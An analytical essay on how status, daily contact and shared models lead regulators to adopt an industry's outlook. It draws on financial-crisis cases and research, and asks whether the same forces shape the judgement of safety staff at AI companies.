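The Dutch supervisors' employer acted on the public's behalf, and those who identified with it rated their own performance slightly higher. A safety insider works for the organisation whose products she is checking, so identifying with her employer could instead be a sign of worse performance. Almost everyone says "we" of their employer, so a high score on the items about the employer would mean little without scores from, say, the company's lawyers or its other engineers for comparison. The items about the movement also measure a possible bias, because somebody who takes criticism of the movement personally may be too slow to accept good news about a model.

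If anyone has asked safety staff at AI companies questions like these, the results are not widely known. The questions would belong in the same before-and-after survey as the five propositions of the employer's outlook. That survey would also need a measure of judgement that doesn't rely on self-assessment. It could adapt Burt's second experiment by giving safety researchers at several companies the same worrying test results, telling some that the model is their own company's and others that it is a rival's, and comparing how severe the two groups think the problem is.

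## How status and daily contact change judgement

An official can come to favour an industry without identifying with it. She may admire the people who argue its case, or find it hard to disappoint someone she will see again tomorrow. These are the status and relationship channels in Kwak's account of cultural capture. Both are hard to distinguish from harmless influence, because successful people often do know more than others, and people who work together learn from each other.

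### Stars in a trivia quiz

As Kwak recounts, the economists Sheryl Ball and Catherine Eckel gave participants a trivia quiz and then named some of them "stars". The participants thought the stars were chosen by score, but the choice was effectively random. The participants then played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Proposers offered more to stars than to other players. They may have thought that people who are good at trivia deserve more, or are more likely to refuse a low offer. Either way, they let apparent success in the quiz affect how they treated people in a different game.

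Status can also affect prices. In *Status in Markets*, Ball, Eckel and colleagues (2001) set up a market in which a range of prices could balance supply and demand. For example, if every seller can produce an item for $4 and every buyer values it at $6, any price in between would do so. In some sessions they gave higher status to the people with the best quiz scores, and in others they assigned it at random. In both cases, the side with higher status got better prices.

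Status doesn't always have this effect when people know it was assigned at random. In another experiment, on contributions to a common fund, people with high and low status behaved alike when they knew their status was random. They behaved differently when they wrongly believed it was based on a game theory quiz. People may need some hint of merit before they treat a rank as real, and finance and AI both offer many such hints.

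### Copying the people at the top

Capture depends more on whether officials adopt high-status people's ideas than on whether they are generous to them. The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White proposed in 2001 that people defer to the skilled to get close enough to learn from them. A learner often can't tell which of a successful person's habits caused the success, so it makes sense to copy many of them. In one society they discuss, people also listen to great turtle hunters on public affairs, though skill at hunting turtles is little evidence of political judgement. Henrich and Gil-White thought prestige mattered most where people find it hard to learn something for themselves.

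Kumru and Vesterlund (2010), in *The Effect of Status on Charitable Giving*, tested copying in the laboratory. They wanted to know why fundraisers approach prominent donors first and then announce the gifts. In their model, two people each have one unit of money to keep or give. A unit given to the charity returns m to both of them, where m is between 0.5 and 1, so giving costs the donor something but benefits the pair. Each person's utility is

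Uᵢ = 1 − gᵢ + m(g_A + g_B) + eᵢ(sⱼ − sᵢ)g_A g_B

Here g is 1 for giving and 0 for keeping, s is a person's status, and e is how much the person cares about status. The last term counts only if both people give, in which case the lower-ranking donor enjoys the association and the higher-ranking one dislikes it.

Suppose m is 0.75, e is 1 and the gap in status is 0.4. The two people then give only if the high-status person moves first. Once he has given, the low-status person gets 1.5 + 0.4 = 1.9 by giving and 1.75 by keeping, so she gives. He can foresee this, and he gives because he gets 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1 if both give and 1 if neither does. If she moves first and gives, he gets 1.1 by giving and 1.75 by keeping, so he keeps his money. She therefore keeps hers too, because giving alone would leave her with 0.75.

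Kumru and Vesterlund gave participants high or low status using a procedure like Ball and colleagues', and varied who contributed first. Low-status followers tended to copy high-status leaders, while high-status followers were reluctant to copy low-status ones. Total contributions were 80% higher when high-status participants led. Copying helped the pairs here because both members earn more when both give.

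Everyone in the experiment knew what a contribution would return, so the followers had nothing to learn from the leader's gift. This makes the experiment good evidence that status itself causes copying. In real fundraising, a wealthy donor may have investigated the charity, and an earlier model by Vesterlund showed that a first gift can credibly signal the charity's quality. Regulators are usually in the position of donors who see such a gift, because an eminent banker who says a product is safe may know something they don't.

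People also seek status for its own sake. Kwak describes an experiment in which participants could see each other's output, and some paid to raise their own or reduce someone else's, although neither changed what they earned. An official with this motive might adopt a view of derivatives partly because sophisticated people hold it, even if she doesn't want a job at a bank.

### Why finance impressed its regulators

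Pay was the most visible source of bankers' status, and regulators who lived in New York and Washington saw it firsthand. Commentators praised finance as a model of the knowledge economy, except during the accounting and analyst scandals of 2001–2002. Some executives bought further prestige through philanthropy. Sanford Weill, the creator of Citigroup, gave Cornell hundreds of millions of dollars, and its medical school bears his name. He also chaired Carnegie Hall's board.

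Finance was glamorous too. *The Bonfire of the Vanities*, *Wall Street* and *Liar's Poker* were unflattering, but they made the rich, swaggering banker a familiar figure. At the peak, financial firms hired 40% of the Princeton seniors who went straight into work. Their recruiters told students at the top universities that finance attracted the best and brightest, so officials who had studied there had heard this before they regulated a bank.

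Academic prestige probably mattered more to the content of regulation. By the 1990s, financial economics had become a branch of applied mathematics, and several of its leading figures, including Nobel laureates, favoured efficient markets and financial innovation. Regulators had to decide whether banks could use statistical models to calculate their own capital requirements. The existing international rules treated a mortgage as half as risky as a commercial loan. Under the standard 8% requirement, a bank needed $8 of capital for every $100 it lent to a company and $4 for every $100 it lent on a house, whoever the borrowers were. Everybody knew this was crude. The alternative was value-at-risk, a method that uses past data to estimate a loss the bank should exceed only rarely, such as on one trading day in a hundred. Officials who couldn't follow the mathematics had to choose between the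 existing rule and a theory that had famous supporters but little practical testing.

It can be sensible to trust famous supporters, as an invented example shows. A supervisor starts out thinking a bank's model is as likely to be sound as unsound. Her own check of such models gives the right verdict 80% of the time, and eminent economists are right 70% of the time, independently of her. If she finds the model unsound and they endorse it, the probability that she is right is

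(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

so she should stand by her own verdict. Now suppose the mathematics gets harder and her check is right only 60% of the time. The probability that she is right falls to 0.39, and she should defer. Technical difficulty therefore gives status more weight even for someone who is perfectly rational.

A supervisor who defers to famous economists goes wrong if she overrates their endorsement of a model. If their fame has little to do with this kind of model and they are right only 55% of the time, she will also be right only 55% of the time by deferring to them, so she shouldn't. She is also likely to make the same mistake as other supervisors, because they all look up to the same economists. Kwak accepts that academic endorsement can be a valid sign that a theory is correct. His list of finance's advantages makes it plausible that status swayed regulators,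 but he has no measure of how much it did.

### "Good people" at Goldman Sachs

Such sympathy appeared more directly in emails from the Securities and Exchange Commission. *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (Kwak, 2016) discusses the agency's investigation of Abacus, a complex mortgage investment that Goldman Sachs had sold before the crisis. James Kidney, a veteran lawyer at the agency, wanted to pursue senior Goldman executives, but others there opposed him, including the head of enforcement, Robert Khuzami. Reid Muoio, who led the team on complex mortgage securities, wrote in an email of "good people who have done one bad thing". Kidney warned his colleagues against adopting the thinking of the people behind these products and joining what he called the "Wall Street Elders".

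Kwak thinks the lawyers wanted to feel part of a sophisticated club, whether or not they wanted to work on Wall Street. The emails show that someone was thinking about sympathy for defendants during the case. But Kwak couldn't judge whether the agency would have won the broader case, and fear of losing it would also explain the decision. Seeing defendants as basically decent is also different from looking up to them, since a lawyer might feel the same about a small-town accountant.

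### The people who will be there tomorrow

Contact at work puts a different kind of pressure on people, because they care what others think of them, especially others who can see what they do and whom they will meet again. Researchers have used trust games, in which one player sends another money and hopes to get some back, to test how being observed affects people. Participants cooperated less when their partners couldn't see what they did. The experimenter kept reshuffling the pairs, often anonymously, so participants had little to gain from a good reputation. They seem to have cared about their partners' opinions for their own sake.

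Alexandre Mas and Enrico Moretti found that both conditions mattered in a supermarket chain. A cashier worked faster when the cashiers sitting behind her, who could see her, were fast. But she didn't respond to cashiers whose shifts hardly overlapped with hers. If she had been picking up good technique, we would expect her to learn most from the colleagues she could see. Her behaviour suggests that she cared about the opinion of people who could see her and whom she would keep meeting. A bank examiner with a desk at the bank works under similar conditions, except that the people around her may want her to find fewer problems.

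Even a single meeting can have some effect. The finance blogger Steve Randy Waldman went to a briefing for bloggers at the US Treasury in November 2009 and came away flattered, grateful and more sympathetic to the officials. "I have been corrupted, a little", he wrote. Kwak, who attended a similar meeting in March 2010, notes that the only material benefit was cookies. Waldman explained that people resist plainly immoral choices, but find it harder to resist the kindness and reciprocity of a personal meeting. He was a critic visiting the government, and his situation was very different from that of a regulator supervising a bank. He also noticed the effect and told his readers, so we can't assume that it changed what he wrote about policy.

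Regular contact could draw regulators towards consumers as easily as towards banks if consumer groups had the staff to visit an agency month after month, but they rarely do. Gary Gensler, who chaired the agency that regulates derivatives, said in early 2011 that it had held 475 meetings in five months on the new financial rules, and that more than 90% were probably with large institutions or corporations. Some of those meetings will have been useful, since the firms had to explain how the rules would affect them, but the meetings also gave officials hundreds of chances to get to know the firms' side.

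Regulators may also go along with firms to avoid conflict at work. The scholars Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite called this one of the most plausible non-economic explanations of capture. An official can have this motive without liking anyone or believing what the firm says.

### Inside the New York Fed

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises several of the largest American banks. After the crisis, its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out what had gone wrong. In his *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009), Beim described supervisors who deferred to banks and colleagues who were afraid to speak up. He noted in a footnote that one supervisor reported seeing capture set in within three weeks on the job.

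Three weeks is very fast for a change of outlook, but long enough to learn how an office expects people to behave. Much of the report concerned the New York Fed's own hierarchy, in which staff spent a long time seeking consensus and were reluctant to disagree with superiors. Another employee didn't want to give an opinion before knowing what the boss thought. An examiner in such an office could stay quiet about a bank without having any particular feelings about bankers. Beim interviewed people after a disaster, when they had good reason to look for a failure of culture. Still, he had unusual access, and the report reflects badly on the institution that commissioned it.

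Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in October 2011 to examine legal and compliance matters at Goldman Sachs. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations, which ProPublica and *This American Life* made public in 2014. At one point, the Fed's supervisors discussed a deal in which Goldman helped the Spanish bank Santander meet its capital requirements. Michael Silva, the senior Fed official at Goldman, thought the deal was legal but shady. After the team questioned Goldman about it, one colleague worried that criticism might discourage the bank from telling the Fed about such deals in future.

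That remark could come from someone who wants to be liked or from someone doing the job well. Examiners rely on bankers to volunteer information, and an examiner who quarrels over every deal may learn less about the next one. But this reasoning justifies politeness at every meeting, so supervisors may never use what they learn.

Segarra also concluded that Goldman lacked a proper firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors disagreed and pressed her to change the finding. The New York Fed fired her in May 2012, after seven months, and denied that the finding was the reason. A judge dismissed her lawsuit in 2014 on legal grounds, so no court ruled on whether the supervision had been too soft. Her recordings are better evidence of how supervisors talked than later recollections are. But they come from one team at one bank, and Segarra, who chose when to record, was already in dispute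 with her colleagues.

### Supervisors at a distance

If closeness makes supervisors lenient, more distant supervisors should be stricter with the same banks. This became testable in November 2014, when the European Central Bank took over direct supervision of the euro area's largest banks, generally those with assets above €30 billion, while national authorities continued to supervise the smaller ones. In *Supranational Supervision* (2022), Rainer Haselmann, Shikhar Singla and Vikrant Vig compared the capital that banks held against loans to the same firm, so differences between borrowers couldn't explain the result. Centrally supervised banks had to hold more capital than locally supervised ones. Local supervisors had been treating larger banks more favourably, and central supervision ended this.

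These results fit the theory well, but closeness isn't the only thing that changed. A national authority may protect a large domestic bank because politicians want it to or because the bank's failure would hurt the country, even if its examiners dislike the bankers. Haselmann, Singla and Vig also found that the banks' risk models became less informative under central supervision, which suggests that local supervisors knew things the central one didn't. Some of their leniency may therefore have reflected good information about particular borrowers, although that would not easily explain why they favoured larger banks.

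Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many American banks with state charters. Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi used this rotation to compare the two in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014). The schedule is set in advance, usually at intervals of 12 or 18 months, so supervisors can't choose to examine a bank when it is in trouble. Federal supervisors downgraded banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Banks also reported worse assets and higher capital ratios under federal supervision.

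States whose supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones also had higher rates of bank failure, which counts against the idea that state supervisors were lenient only because they understood the banks better. Agarwal and colleagues attributed the gap mainly to the weight that state supervisors gave to the local economy, and partly to differences in resources. They found no support for explanations based on supervisors' self-interest, such as the hope of a job at a bank. Concern for local businesses can lead to the same lenient ratings as capture, but it is a different motive. The researchers did not measure friendships or how often supervisors met bankers.

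Distance can also make supervision weaker. Radhakrishnan Gopalan, Ankit Kalda and Asaf Manela found in *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (2021) that after the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency closed field offices, the banks those offices had supervised borrowed more relative to their capital and became riskier. If the nearby supervisors had only been sympathetic to the banks, losing them should not have had this effect. Closeness seems to give supervisors both knowledge of a bank and sympathy for it, and which one matters more depends on the supervisor and the bank.

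### AI executives and policymakers

Researchers have looked for the same channels in AI policy. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed experts from government, universities and civil society, most of them in the United States, in January and February 2024. They held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes, one with a group, and avoided anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Interviewees saw a table of ways industry can influence policy and said which mattered most.

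Experts raised status in seven interviews, compared with 15 for agenda-setting (influencing what policymakers discuss) and 13 for direct advocacy. They described two kinds of status, technical and social. Some executives who opposed regulation dismissed outside experts as out of date and argued that the people who actually build AI understand it and aren't worried. One interviewee said elected officials wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Personal relationships mattered too, especially for lobbyists and for one very sociable executive.

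No interviewee suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak thought bank regulators identified with finance. Admiration can apparently affect the judgement of regulators who don't identify with the industry. Most interviewees didn't think the industry had captured American AI policy at that point, though many worried about how much influence it had.

These interviews record what observers believed about policymakers. They don't measure whether any official changed a decision because an executive impressed him. The table may also have prompted interviewees to mention channels they would not have thought of themselves. And technical status often reflects real knowledge. A former congressional staffer recalled a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked against cybercrime. They gave Congress both helpful information and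 points that suited the company.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than others did, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited significantly more research and legal sources. Status would explain less of companies' influence if they persuaded officials by supplying the most evidence, but the public record doesn't show them overwhelming officials with research. Companies may make their best case in private meetings, so this doesn't mean they rely on prestige.

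### Pay, models and prestige

Unlike these policymakers, safety staff can usually follow the technical argument themselves, so an executive's confident manner should impress them less. But they also have far more reason to respect their colleagues, many of whom have built systems that few others could build.

The companies also have more money. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the average stipend for a doctoral student in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. The comparison exaggerates the gap between academic and company research jobs, because doctoral students are trainees and the salary isn't specific to safety researchers. High pay can also buy agreement directly, apart from any effect of status. But young researchers choosing between a university and a company will almost certainly notice that the company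 places a higher value on their work.

Access to models matters at least as much to a researcher's standing. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than any university can afford. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers think they have to join a company to work on the best models, and that some feel their work is less relevant without that access. But access varies within companies, and some employees say they have little more than academics do, so a company job may raise a researcher's standing more than it helps their research.

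Competition for places adds to the prestige. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, rose roughly twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. When a field turns away so many people, those who get in have reason to feel they have joined an elite, much as Wall Street's recruits did. MATS isn't a company, though, and many applicants simply want to reduce the dangers of AI.

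Status may also affect which research people do. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations happen inside a model, has attracted many new researchers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge misguided and attributed it to the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and of associated grantmakers. If he is right, researchers copied a prestigious company much as the followers in Kumru and Vesterlund's experiment copied prestigious donors. But they also had other reasons, since Anthropic's researchers had published results that others could build on, and students could find funding and supervisors. Google DeepMind later pulled back from part of its own work on the subject, so prestigious companies don't all favour the same research.

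Status could make a safety researcher either more or less likely to adopt her company's views. A researcher who is famous in her own right needs her manager's approval less and may find it easier to disagree. A newcomer whose standing comes entirely from the company's name risks more damage to her self-image if she decides that the company is doing harm. Nobody appears to have compared the two groups.

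### An argument about working as a moderate

In August 2025, members of the rationalist forum LessWrong argued about whether friendly work with AI companies improves or distorts a person's judgement. Shlegeris (2025) argued in *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* that such work can improve judgement. He works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that develops safety measures and tries to persuade companies to adopt them. He used "moderates" for people who seek changes that would burden AI companies relatively little, and "radicals" for people who campaign for burdensome restrictions on how anyone develops AI.

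Shlegeris agreed with the common complaint that moderates can become too friendly to the companies, but he thought their audience gave them a large advantage. Company staff know a lot about AI, so they notice when he bluffs and can challenge a specific step in his argument. He makes specific requests and can see whether anyone acts on them. He also expects to change his mind, because he often learns from the people he talks to. Radicals get much less of this correction because they mostly address politicians and the public, who know less about AI and whose attention is hard to get.

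One commenter replied that friendliness itself has large effects, because the better you know people and the more time you spend with them, the harder it is to see them as doing harm. The commenter considered this the most basic force behind regulatory capture and thought it would affect agreeable people more. The answer was that moderates mostly deal with the companies' safety researchers, who aren't generally doing anything bad, but that there might still be a weaker effect. Working with the people who make models more capable could distort safety researchers' views, and those researchers could then influence outsiders. The commenter accepted this as a fair point.

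This defence is much weaker for safety insiders than for outside collaborators. An insider may share projects, meetings and deadlines with the people who train and release the models, the same people she might have to accuse of doing harm. Shlegeris himself wrote that working inside an AI company carries substantial risks for one's judgement, and he distinguished those risks from the effects of seeking modest changes from outside.

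Another commenter accepted that expert feedback is valuable but pointed out that it comes from company staff, who have their own view of reality. Anyone who wants to persuade them learns to use arguments they find natural and to accept limits they regard as fixed. Staff will quickly catch a mistake about how a model works, but they are less likely to catch one that everyone at the company makes.

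Another worry was that moderates, who have relationships to maintain, can't speak as freely about the companies as radicals can. Shlegeris agreed, but thought this did more damage to a group's shared understanding than to an individual's own. He could still be blunt in private, sometimes in quite large groups. A critic replied that this was partly a disadvantage, because people who disagree with a private remark can't challenge it.

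Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment, offered an explanation that relied less on contact. He argued that moderates are selected for believing things that sound moderate, and cited a 2020 forecast whose median date for transformative AI was around 2050. Others objected that the forecast had wide error bars and gave about a 25% chance of such AI by 2040. Nobody can tell from a bad forecast whether its author wanted to please colleagues, chose like-minded colleagues or made an ordinary mistake.

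Critics can also influence the companies. Asked what moderates had achieved, Shlegeris pointed to companies' research on AI control, which means limiting the damage a model could do even if it were working against its users. Google DeepMind had included AI control in its safety plan. A sceptic thought the idea was obvious and that the companies would probably have pursued it anyway. Neither could show what the companies would have done without the contact.

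The participants mostly argued from their own experience, but the experiments on contact suggest a way to test the disagreement. People conform more when others are watching, but what they have learned should affect their anonymous answers too. A company could ask a random half of its safety staff in a team meeting how likely a particular safeguard is to fail, and ask the other half anonymously. If the staff in the meeting were more optimistic, that would point to social pressure. Anonymous answers might also become more optimistic after a year of close work with a product team, either because the staff had learned something or because they had grown fond of their colleagues. If they had learned something, they should have become better at predicting which safeguards fail.

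## How shared models decide which risks are seen

Buiter thought the Federal Reserve saw reality as an industry does. Officials may also come to do this because they share the industry's frame, the set of concepts and models people use to judge which facts are relevant. People acquire frames through their training, the vocabulary of their colleagues and the data their institution collects. Hardly anyone then thinks of asking an awkward question, so nobody has to suppress it.

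Mortgage securities show how much risk a model can hide. Before the crisis, banks pooled home loans and sold the right to the payments in slices. *What Were They Thinking?* (Golub, Kaya and Reay, 2015) explains that the senior slice lost money only if a fifth or more of the pool defaulted, so rating agencies typically gave it their top grade. In an invented pool of 100 mortgages, each has a 5% chance of default in a given year. If the defaults are independent, more than 20 will happen in about one year in 50 million. But if house prices fall across the country one year in 20, each mortgage might have a 30% chance of default in those years and a 3.7% chance in others. The average is still 5%, but more than 20 mortgages now default in about one year in 20.

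These two models fit records from years of rising prices almost equally well, since both predict a few scattered defaults in such years. An analyst who uses the first model can refine her estimate of the default rate for years without asking whether prices could fall everywhere at once.

### A warning at Greenspan's farewell

The Jackson Hole symposium in August 2005 was about the legacy of Alan Greenspan, who was about to retire as chairman of the Federal Reserve. Raghuram Rajan, a finance professor at Chicago who was then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), gave a paper on whether financial development had made the world riskier. He later said that he had expected to conclude it had made the world safer, but changed his mind after looking at the data.

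Rajan's argument was mostly about pay. Investment managers' pay depended heavily on how their returns compared with their rivals', which tempted them to take risks that pay a little extra in most years and cause a disaster in a few. Suppose a fund insures others against an event that happens one year in 20. It earns an extra 2% in a normal year and loses 60% when the event happens, so on average it loses 1.1% a year. But it has a 77% chance of going five years without the event, and during that time investors can't easily tell its manager from a skilled one. Managers also had a reason to take the same risks as each other, because nobody gets much blame for losing money when everyone else does. Rajan thought these incentives made a catastrophic meltdown more likely, though still improbable.

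Donald Kohn, a governor of the Federal Reserve, replied that the new instruments let institutions spread risk and made the financial system more resilient. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called the premise of Rajan's paper "slightly Luddite". Rajan later compared himself to an early Christian among half-starved lions. But the economist Hyun Song Shin supported him in a formal commentary, and Alan Blinder defended him from the floor.

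The episode is a slightly awkward example of a frame, because Rajan had much the same training as his critics and they understood his question. The frame seems instead to have put the burden of proof on Rajan. His audience already had a well-developed theory of why spreading risk makes each bank safer, and he was asking them to give it up for a danger that had not yet appeared in the data. His critics were mainly academics and officials, so the episode also isn't direct evidence that the theory came from bankers.

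### What the Fed's committee discussed

Two months before Rajan's talk, the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee heard five staff briefings during a long discussion of the housing market. One economist warned that houses might be overpriced by as much as 20%, while others thought the prices had sound causes or that mortgage insurers could absorb the losses. Susan Bies, a governor, pointed out that private firms were repackaging risky loans and that supervisors had no clear way to object when a bank passed the risk on. By the end, several members had called the briefings comforting or reassuring, and Bies herself said she was "not overly concerned".

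Golub and colleagues found this discussion in the committee's transcripts, which the Fed releases after five years. They counted terms in every meeting from 2003 to 2007. Words related to inflation usually came up hundreds of times in a meeting, but subprime mortgages and the securities built on them rarely came up until 2007. The committee had also forgotten a recent warning, the near-collapse in 1998 of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose enormous borrowings nobody had added up. Members discussed it at length that year, but after one follow-up call they mentioned the fund only twice, in passing, from 1999 to 2006.

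Golub and colleagues weighed four explanations for this lack of attention: capture, Greenspan's free-market ideology, unrealistic economic models and the institution's routines. They found no evidence that officials had profited personally, though public documents would be unlikely to show it. They considered cognitive capture much more plausible than corruption but very hard to prove.

Some of their other findings are evidence against the idea that the committee's outlook came from daily contact with bankers. In four of the Fed's regional reports from 2005 and 2006, officials cited contacts in manufacturing, construction and retail about seven times as often as contacts in finance. Committee members did have their own contacts in finance, but staff from the Fed's supervision division, who dealt with banks most closely, took part in only four of the committee's meetings between 1996 and 2007.

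Ideology explains part of the record. Greenspan believed that lenders' self-interest protected the system better than regulators could. But he also warned in May 2005 that badly managed derivatives could cause instability, and his colleagues praised his openness to data. Golub and colleagues think the committee held more specific beliefs: that monetary policy should aim at inflation, that markets mostly discipline themselves, and that the Fed could clean up after a bubble more cheaply than it could prevent one. They call this last approach "post hoc interventionism", and the Fed's apparent success after the technology bubble burst in 2000 had made it look like a tested policy.

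Economic models influenced the committee indirectly, through the staff's forecasts. The efficient market hypothesis, which Turner described as part of the British regulator's DNA, never appears in the committee's transcripts from 1996 to 2007. But the staff used a model in which house prices affected the economy mainly by making consumers feel richer or poorer, and which could not represent a chain of failing banks. In September 2007 the Fed's research director admitted that much of what had happened in financial markets "doesn't even directly feed into our models".

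Golub and colleagues argue that the committee's routines were crucial because they kept doubts from accumulating. Members spoke in turn for about five minutes each, so a worry raised by one might get no answer from the next. When Bies asked about the new mortgage securities in September 2005, Greenspan spoke next and proposed a coffee break. The committee then spent much of its time on the interest rate and the exact wording of its public statement. Members also relied on the staff's forecast document, and more than 60% of their references to it from 2005 to 2007 were supportive. In the main part of the January 2006 edition, 3 of the 51 pages were about finance.

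These details are convincing evidence of how the meetings worked, but weaker evidence of why the committee missed the crisis. Its job was to set interest rates, so we should expect it to talk about inflation. A committee that took financial danger seriously could also have changed its routines and invited the supervisors, so the routines may partly have resulted from its beliefs. The evidence includes no comparison with a central bank that had different routines and saw the crisis coming.

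*Seeing Like the Fed* (Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz, 2017) puts more weight on economics itself. The researchers studied the transcripts with topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each text belongs to each group. Their working paper, *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the Financial Crisis of 2008*, covers meetings from 2000 to 2008. Macroeconomics dominated throughout, while members discussed housing, subprime loans and the new securities separately and never connected them. Even after Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the committee showed surprisingly little recognition of how serious the collapse was.

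Committee members rarely cited academic theory, but they could still think in its categories. Macroeconomics divides the economy into categories such as consumption, investment and employment. In December 2006, Ben Bernanke, by then chairman, reasoned that even if housing was in trouble, the troubled part was about 15% of the economy and the rest was 85%. That arithmetic made sense for spending and jobs, but it left out the banks that had borrowed against mortgages, whose losses could spread to the other 85%.

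### Where the frame came from

The IMF made a similar mistake, even though its economists deal mainly with governments and banks had no obvious influence over it. In April 2006, its report on financial stability said that spreading credit risk among more investors had helped make the system more resilient. In 2011, its Independent Evaluation Office blamed groupthink, "intellectual capture" and a general belief that a major crisis in a large rich country was unlikely. By intellectual capture, it meant that IMF staff were too impressed by the reputation and expertise of national authorities, such as the Fed. Rajan's warning had little effect on the IMF's work even though he was its chief economist.

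One official body can therefore adopt a frame from another out of deference to central bankers, just as regulators in Kwak's account adopt frames out of deference to bankers. The banks could still have been the original source, since they funded research, hired economists and demonstrated the new models in use. But to establish that, an investigator would have to trace the idea back through the Fed and the universities.

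Rilinger (2023), in *Who captures whom?*, attempted that kind of tracing for California's electricity market. Between 1998 and 2001, sellers had the power to push up wholesale prices, and regulators failed to detect how widespread this was. Using three archives and interviews, Rilinger found that the regulators had the basic nature of the marketplace wrong, rather than lacking information or being distracted from the evidence by sellers, as the existing explanation held. He calls this a worldview problem and traced it to earlier, more gradual influence by the utilities. The utilities were later harmed by the worldview they had shaped, because they had to buy electricity at the inflated prices.

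Timing matters because a false report can mislead a regulator in a week, but a worldview takes years to form. Someone who studied only the regulators' contacts during the price crisis would have wrongly blamed the sellers. So would someone who assumed that whoever gained must have done the capturing, a mistake Carpenter and Moss also found in research after Stigler. Industry did influence officials in California, but neither side could have recognised that influence as serving the industry's interests, because in the end it didn't.

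The habits of officials' own discipline can also lead them to miss risks in a way that suits an industry. By Carpenter and Moss's standard this isn't capture, since the industry did not cause it. What officials miss gives some clue to where their frame came from. If it came from the industry's interests, they should mostly miss dangers that would be expensive for the industry to fix, but if it came from their discipline, they should also miss things the industry would badly want them to see. The Fed's record fits both, because light regulation made banks a great deal of money before the crisis, and the failure to see the crisis coming helped ruin several of them.

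AI companies have also overlooked developments that mattered to their business. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind from 2018, recalls in *What just happened?* (2026) that the few people there who thought seriously about human-level AI at the time mostly believed it would have to learn in some kind of body, such as an avatar in a virtual world. The company therefore paid little attention to OpenAI's first language models. It began a serious language-model effort in 2020, after the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving arrived from OpenAI and argued that language already contains much of what people know about the world. Commercial interest can't explain why DeepMind's scientists held their earlier belief, because that belief lost the company its lead.

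### What company safety teams publish

If a company's frame affects which dangers its researchers notice, their publications should differ from those of university researchers. Ilan Strauss and colleagues tested this in 2025. They selected 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. They compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities that are strong in AI.

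The companies had increasingly focused their research on work done before release, namely aligning models with their developers' intentions and testing them, and less on problems that appear in use, such as bias. Strauss and colleagues also found large gaps in research on medical and financial uses, misinformation, addictive features, false statements by models and copyright. Several of these could expose a company to lawsuits or force it to change a popular product.

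In 2024, Oscar Delaney and colleagues sorted a narrower sample of 80 papers, published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024, by their approach to preventing large-scale accidents and misuse. They found few or no papers in three areas where they also expected companies' incentives to remain weak: building systems that are safe by design, studying how multiple AI systems interact, and deliberately training flawed models to study the flaws. At least one of these gaps has since closed, as Anthropic has published several studies with deliberately flawed models.

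Neither pattern shows that company researchers can't see the neglected problems. Companies have the models before release and universities don't, so it makes sense for company staff to study them then. Many safety researchers also joined companies because they feared catastrophes more than bias, and they would probably have chosen similar topics at a university. Separating this selection effect from the employer's influence would require following the same researchers as they move between universities and companies.

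Researchers outside the companies have similar habits. Nguyen and Barnett (2026), in *PSA*, observe that much of the safety community works on things like capability evaluations, risk assessment, policy and demonstrations, rather than directly on aligning future systems with what people want. Many of those who do work on alignment try to make current models behave well, in the hope that those models will help align their successors. Nguyen and Barnett don't call this a mistake, and neither of them works on alignment. A preference common across the whole field is more likely to come from shared training, funders or beliefs about what is feasible than from any one employer.

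Ngo has blamed the field's shared training. In an earlier post, quoted in *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, he said that researchers had given up some clarity about advanced AI to conform to "the ML ontology", the concepts of mainstream machine learning. Those concepts favour what benchmarks can measure. One of the researchers behind *Safetywashing*, a study of safety benchmarks, commented under Ngo's later post that about half the benchmarks they tested were highly correlated with models' general abilities. A team could therefore improve its scores on those benchmarks largely by building a more capable model.

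Published papers are also an incomplete record of what people think. A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff said in the same comments that the company advised researchers how to answer questions about human extinction. They were to say that such alarmism came from science fiction and that DeepMind's AI would be safe by design, then move on to benefits for health or the climate. Changing this took months of internal argument. The resistance came from middle managers who didn't know enough about the technology to take the danger seriously, rather than from the top. Researchers who used the approved answer may not have believed it, but a newcomer would have heard it everywhere.

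### "Someone else will build it"

Most frontier AI companies believe that advanced AI is coming anyway, and many outsiders agree. If a rival would do the same work at the same time, a company adds little harm by doing it itself. But this justifies working at the frontier only if the company is more careful than whoever would replace it, and if the harm from speeding up everyone else doesn't outweigh the benefit of that care. Even then, the argument covers only work that others would have done anyway, and gives no reason to do that work sooner.

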